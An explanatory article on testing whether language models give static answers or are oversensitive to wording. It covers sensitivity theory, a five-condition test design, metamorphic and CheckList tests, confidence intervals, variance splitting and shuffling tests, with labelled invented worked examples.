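The paper tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, $\|\Delta h\|$ grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound grew with it. The authors conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier groups images of the same kind together.

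A large upper bound doesn't mean that the difference is large. If $g=(1,0)$ and $\Delta h=(0,70)$, the bound is 70 but the predicted difference is 0. A first-order approximation is also least reliable when $\Delta h$ is large. The comparison with image classifiers has another problem. The paper scaled the classifiers' activations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 can't be on that scale, and it may have grown partly because the activations became longer. A fairer test would scale the activations of both kinds of model the same way, and compare rewordings of one question with prompts containing different questions.

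Another test of the account was an intervention that copied the activation of one prompt into the run of another. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without copying, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 with copying at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the model's depth. But almost any theory would predict this, because copying makes the two runs more alike, and copying later leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge again.

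In nine of the 11 models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. This doesn't necessarily mean the answers were static, because a template that raised the logits of A, B, C and D by 5 each would add a lot of variation without changing which option had the highest logit. The 12 templates also differed in how likely they made a letter as the next token, since some ended with "Answer:" and others with the last option.

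The inequality applies equally to changes in content, where it may be more useful. If the activations for the car wash and the coffee shop are almost identical at some layer, and nothing later can recover the difference, the model has to give both the same answer. A small bound can therefore explain a static answer, whereas a large bound only permits the answer to change and so doesn't explain an unstable one.

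### Functions that depend on few inputs

Another line of theory concerns what transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can easily learn. It starts from *average sensitivity*. For a yes/no function $f$ of $n$ bits, this is the number of single bits whose reversal would change the output, averaged over all inputs:

$$\mathrm{as}(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x)\neq f(x^{(i)})\bigr],$$

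where $x^{(i)}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ reversed. A constant function has an average sensitivity of 0, and a function that copies the first bit has 1. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, has the maximum of $n$, because reversing any bit changes it.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proved that transformers computing highly sensitive functions of long inputs occupy isolated points in parameter space. A small change to the parameters spoils the computation, so transformers have difficulty learning such functions and tend to learn less sensitive ones.

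The theorem doesn't show that this causes static answers. It concerns an average over all possible strings, most of which look nothing like a real prompt. Getting the car-wash question right also doesn't require high sensitivity, since the answer depends on only a few words. A model that always followed the errand could have the same low average sensitivity as one that always followed the distance, so the theorem doesn't explain why Li and colleagues found that replacing the distance shifted Qwen3-8B's preference more than replacing the errand did.

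The theorem also doesn't rule out oversensitivity, because a function can have low average sensitivity even if changing one separator character greatly changes its output. The theorem is more relevant to tasks in which nearly every input matters, such as determining whether a long list contains an odd number of negations. Writing out intermediate results makes even this task easier, since each step then depends only on the previous result and the next item.

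## How to test a model for static answers

If a model gives the same answer after a content change, its output may not depend on the question, or the new question may be too hard for it. It is more reliable to test the same items under several conditions and compare the results. Suppose a passage states that a ferry leaves the island at 9:00 and the mainland at 14:00, and the original question is "When does the ferry leave the island?"

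| Condition | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same prompt again | Measures how often answers change by chance |
| Form change | "What is the ferry's departure time from the island?" | Measures how often answers change after any edit of this size |
| Content change | "When does the ferry leave the mainland?" | Tests whether the answer follows the meaning |
| Question removed | The passage alone | Shows which answers the rest of the prompt can produce |
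| Question swapped | "Who painted the ceiling?", from another item | Shows the same with a prompt that still contains a question |

Repetition alone is too weak a baseline. Yang and colleagues edited medical descriptions in four ways and asked two Llama models three questions about each. The edit had a larger effect than repetition in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, model and question, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not significantly larger than a paraphrase's.

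The paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the content change does. On one question, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when a paraphrase altered 60%.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", and the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Adding one year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had about the same effect as a paraphrase. Checks like these are easy to run, and a test that fails them can't support any conclusion about subtler edits.

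The five conditions give different patterns for different models:

| Condition | Static model | Oversensitive model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Few changes | Few changes | Few changes |
| Form change | Few changes | Many changes | Few changes |
| Content change | Hardly more changes than after a form change | Many changes, often to a wrong answer | Nearly always changes to the new correct answer |
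| Question removed | Usually the same answer | No fixed pattern | Usually a different answer, or a request for the question |
| Question swapped | Usually the same answer | No fixed pattern | An answer to the new question, or a reply that the passage doesn't contain one |

The row for removed questions is the least decisive, because a sound model can sometimes work out the question from the options.

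### Running the test

1. Write the edits and the correct answer to each edited item. Have someone who has not seen the model's answers check them.
2. Decide in advance how to extract an answer from a reply and when two answers count as the same.
3. Run every prompt in a new conversation, with the same model version and temperature. Mix the conditions together, so that an unannounced update to the model can't affect only one of them.
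4. For each item, record whether the answer differs from the original one and whether it is correct.

Unreadable replies are best reported separately. *VisualFLIP* (2026) measures how often a model gives the same answer to two images that need different answers. If a reply contains no readable answer, the benchmark counts the pair as neither a match nor a correct response. Otherwise, two replies that broke off early would look like a static answer. In a test that counts changed answers, an unreadable reply could wrongly look like a response to the edit.

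### Invariance and directional tests

Similarly, software engineers often test programs without knowing the correct output for a given input. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by checking how the outputs for related inputs compare.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues applied this idea to language systems with a method called CheckList. An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the output the same, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet about an airline. A *directional test* makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Neither test requires labels for the original tweets.

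In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment system failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that switched locations and 34.6% of the directional tests that added negative phrases. A BERT model never failed the directional test. But a program that gave every tweet the same score would pass both tests, because the first requires the score to stay the same and the second requires only that it not rise. A directional test can reveal a static answer only if it requires the output to change.

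Another of CheckList's directional tests comes closer. It starts with two questions that mean the same thing and changes a name in one, so the system should now label them as different. Two models failed this test 35% and 30% of the time. A program that always answered "different" would pass, so a tester also needs edits that give two different questions the same meaning.

The form and content changes in the five-condition test are invariance and directional tests on the same items. Their weak point is the quality of the edits. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested three language models on 561,297 groups of related inputs and found that false alarms were still a major problem, so someone should read a sample of the failures before counting them.

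### An invented example with 200 items

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 200 items under three conditions, and every content change requires a new answer.

| Condition | Changed answers | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 8 | 4% | 2.0–7.7% |
| Paraphrase | 20 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% |
| Content change | 120 | 60% | 53.1–66.5% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula. For a rate $\hat p$ among $n$ items, with $z=1.96$, it is

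$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's interval over the more familiar $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which is too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If no answers changed in 200 repeats, the familiar interval would run from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 1.9%.

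The overlap between the intervals for repetition and paraphrase doesn't settle whether the wording had an effect. Because both conditions use the same items, the tester can compare them item by item. Suppose 18 answers changed only after the paraphrase, 6 changed only on repetition and 2 changed both times. The difference is (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval of 1.3 to 10.7. The model is therefore somewhat oversensitive.

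The gap between 60% and 10% shows that the model often responds to the content. But all 200 edits required a new answer, and the model gave the same answer as before on 80 of them.

Even 40% is probably too low an estimate of the share of static answers, because some of the 120 changes may be responses to the wording. Suppose the model follows the content on a share $r$ of the items and always changes its answer there. On the rest, suppose it changes its answer as often as after a paraphrase. Then

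$$0.60=r+0.10(1-r),$$

which gives $r\approx0.56$. On these assumptions, about 44% of the items get an answer that does not depend on the edited content.

A changed answer can still be wrong, so the tester also has to mark the answers to the edited items:

| Answer after the content change | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Unchanged | 4 | 76 | 80 |

Only 90 of the 200 answers, or 45%, changed to the correct one. In four other cases, the model's original answer was wrong, and the edit happened to make it right. Those four answers raise accuracy on the edited items to 47%, but they are not evidence that the model followed the edit.

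The other two conditions help explain the 80 unchanged answers. If an answer also stays the same with the question removed or swapped, the rest of the prompt is enough to produce it. If it changes in both conditions, the model is using part of the question but not the part the tester edited.

### Splitting the variance of stated confidence

Confidence is a number, so a tester can measure how much it varies instead of counting changes. In this invented example, two models each rate their confidence on three questions in three wordings:

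| Question | Model A | Mean | Model B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 85, 90 | 85 | 95, 90, 85 | 90 |
| 2 | 85, 85, 85 | 85 | 60, 65, 70 | 65 |
| 3 | 90, 80, 85 | 85 | 30, 35, 25 | 30 |

The total variance of the confidence $c$ has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_q(\bar c_q)}_{\text{between questions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\mathrm{Var}_w(c_{qw})]}_{\text{within a question}}$$

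Here $c_{qw}$ is the confidence for question $q$ in wording $w$, and $\bar c_q$ is the mean for question $q$.

| | Between questions | Within a question | Share between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 11.1 | 0% |
| Model B | 605.6 | 16.7 | 97% |

Model A's confidence varies with the wording of a question but not with the question itself. Nearly all the variation in Model B's confidence comes from the question, though it also varies slightly more with the wording than Model A's does. A test of robustness to paraphrases would therefore favour Model A. Lin compares stability like Model A's to that of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at its maximum, so its steady reading is little guide to the temperature.

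The share between questions doesn't show whether the confidence is right, since confidence could depend on something irrelevant, such as the length of the question. Testing that requires AUROC or another measure that uses correct answers. The tester should also supply the same answer with every wording of a question, because rewording might otherwise change the model's answer and the confidence it deserves. Repeating the test with a second answer to each question shows whether confidence also depends on the answer.

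*Brittlebench* applies the same split to whether answers are correct. Variation between wordings accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open models it tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But this split can't reveal a static answer. A program that always prints "yes" is right on some questions and wrong on others however they are worded, so all of its variance lies between questions.

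Two tasks can have the same average accuracy but differ in how much results vary within each question and between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on word problems about tables were more consistent for each question than results on logic problems, but varied more between questions.

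The within-question part also includes chance, and separating chance from the effect of wording takes several runs of each wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran each wording 100 times, calculated how often the model gave a particular verdict, and subtracted the variance expected from chance. If the true rate is 50%, that variance is 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a spread of 5 points between wordings would be no evidence of oversensitivity.

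### The shuffling test

With free-text answers, it is hard to say when an answer has changed. A *shuffling test* checks instead whether the answers fit their own questions better than they fit other questions:

1. Score how well each answer fits its question, and average the scores. The scores can come from people, an automatic judge, or the probability a model assigns to each answer after each question, which is how Wang and colleagues detected template collapse.
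2. Reassign the answers to the questions at random and calculate the average again.
3. Repeat this $B$ times, for example 999.
4. Count the shuffled averages that are at least as high as the true one, $N_{\ge}$, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+N_{\ge}}{B+1}.$$

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses this formula to test whether people's and models' answers to paired puzzles are independent.

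If a model gives the same answer to every question, shuffling changes nothing, so all 999 shuffled averages equal the true one and $p$ is 1. If the answers vary but are unrelated to the questions, the true average usually falls somewhere among the shuffled ones. If no shuffled average is as high as the true one, $p$ is 0.001.

A low $p$ shows that some dependence exists but not how much, so the tester should also report the gap between the true and shuffled averages. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used shuffling in a test of image questions. On 20.2% of the questions, models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. When the researchers shuffled the scores obtained without images across questions, that share still averaged 17.0%, so coincidence would produce most of the original figure. None of 999 shuffles reached 20.2%, so the excess was real,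 but it was only 3.2 percentage points.

Shuffling among unrelated questions makes the test too easy, because vocabulary alone can reveal the true pairing. Shuffling within groups of similar questions, such as several about the same timetable, is better.

Groups also help to account for a model's habit of giving some answers more often than others. *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026) tested whether models' mistakes in naming the emotion in a video matched the choices of a minority of human viewers. Suppose 30% of a model's mistakes in one group are "sad" and 10% are "fear". If a minority of viewers called a video sad or fearful, the model's mistake would match one of their choices 40% of the time from habit alone. Shuffling the mistakes within each group produces a baseline that includes these matches.

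### Common mistakes

The test needs easy, hard and unanswerable questions, because constant confidence is correct if every question is equally hard. If Model A gets 85% of equally hard questions right, its ratings of about 85% are appropriate. The tester should confirm that the model's accuracy differs between the three groups.

Editing a question can change its difficulty along with its content. Templates like those in the coding test by Honarvar and colleagues reduce this risk. Each of their templates came with a reference solution, and a program compared its results with those of the language model's code on random inputs. Another control is to treat the edited item as the original in half of the pairs, so that neither version is always the new one.

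Paraphrasing a question can also change its difficulty. *Brittlebench* found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o had little effect on most models and sometimes raised accuracy. This may be because GPT-4o put the questions into more standard language. If so, machine-written paraphrases would underestimate how sensitive models are to the ways people write.

An automatic judge that ignores the question can't tell whether a model's answer depends on it. To check for this, the tester can give the judge answers paired with the wrong questions and see whether the scores fall. Consistent scores are not enough to show that a judge is good. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, as it would be for any judge that repeated its scores, however bad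 those scores were.

High agreement with people can also be misleading. When Balepur and colleagues developed BenchMarker, they compared judges with human labels for writing errors in student exam questions. GPT-5 agreed with 87% of the labels, but a judge that always reported no error would have agreed with 93%.

A model may have memorised a published question and recall the answer even when the tester rewords the question or removes part of it. BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and models tended to be more accurate on those items. The true share may be higher, because the search missed some items that people could find. New items are safest. If the tester has to use public ones, it helps to report results separately for those that appear online.

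Repeating one prompt many times measures random variation in the answers precisely, but doesn't show how other wordings would change them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate language learners' responses, points out that agreement between runs generalises only to the prompt and model tested. The response format also matters when a model is asked to state its confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats and concluded that it was not a stable property of the model.

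More items do not solve this problem. If results vary between items with variance $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ and between wordings with variance $\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2$, the variance of the average score from $N$ items and $V$ wordings is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{V}.$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is about 50% and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With only one wording, the standard error is 4.6 points for 200 items and still 3.0 points for 20,000. Repeated runs do not count as extra items, and Lin warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants.

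The largest source of error differs between tests. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that on a safety benchmark with automatic judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies every factor, so that the main test can include more variations of the factor that adds the most error.
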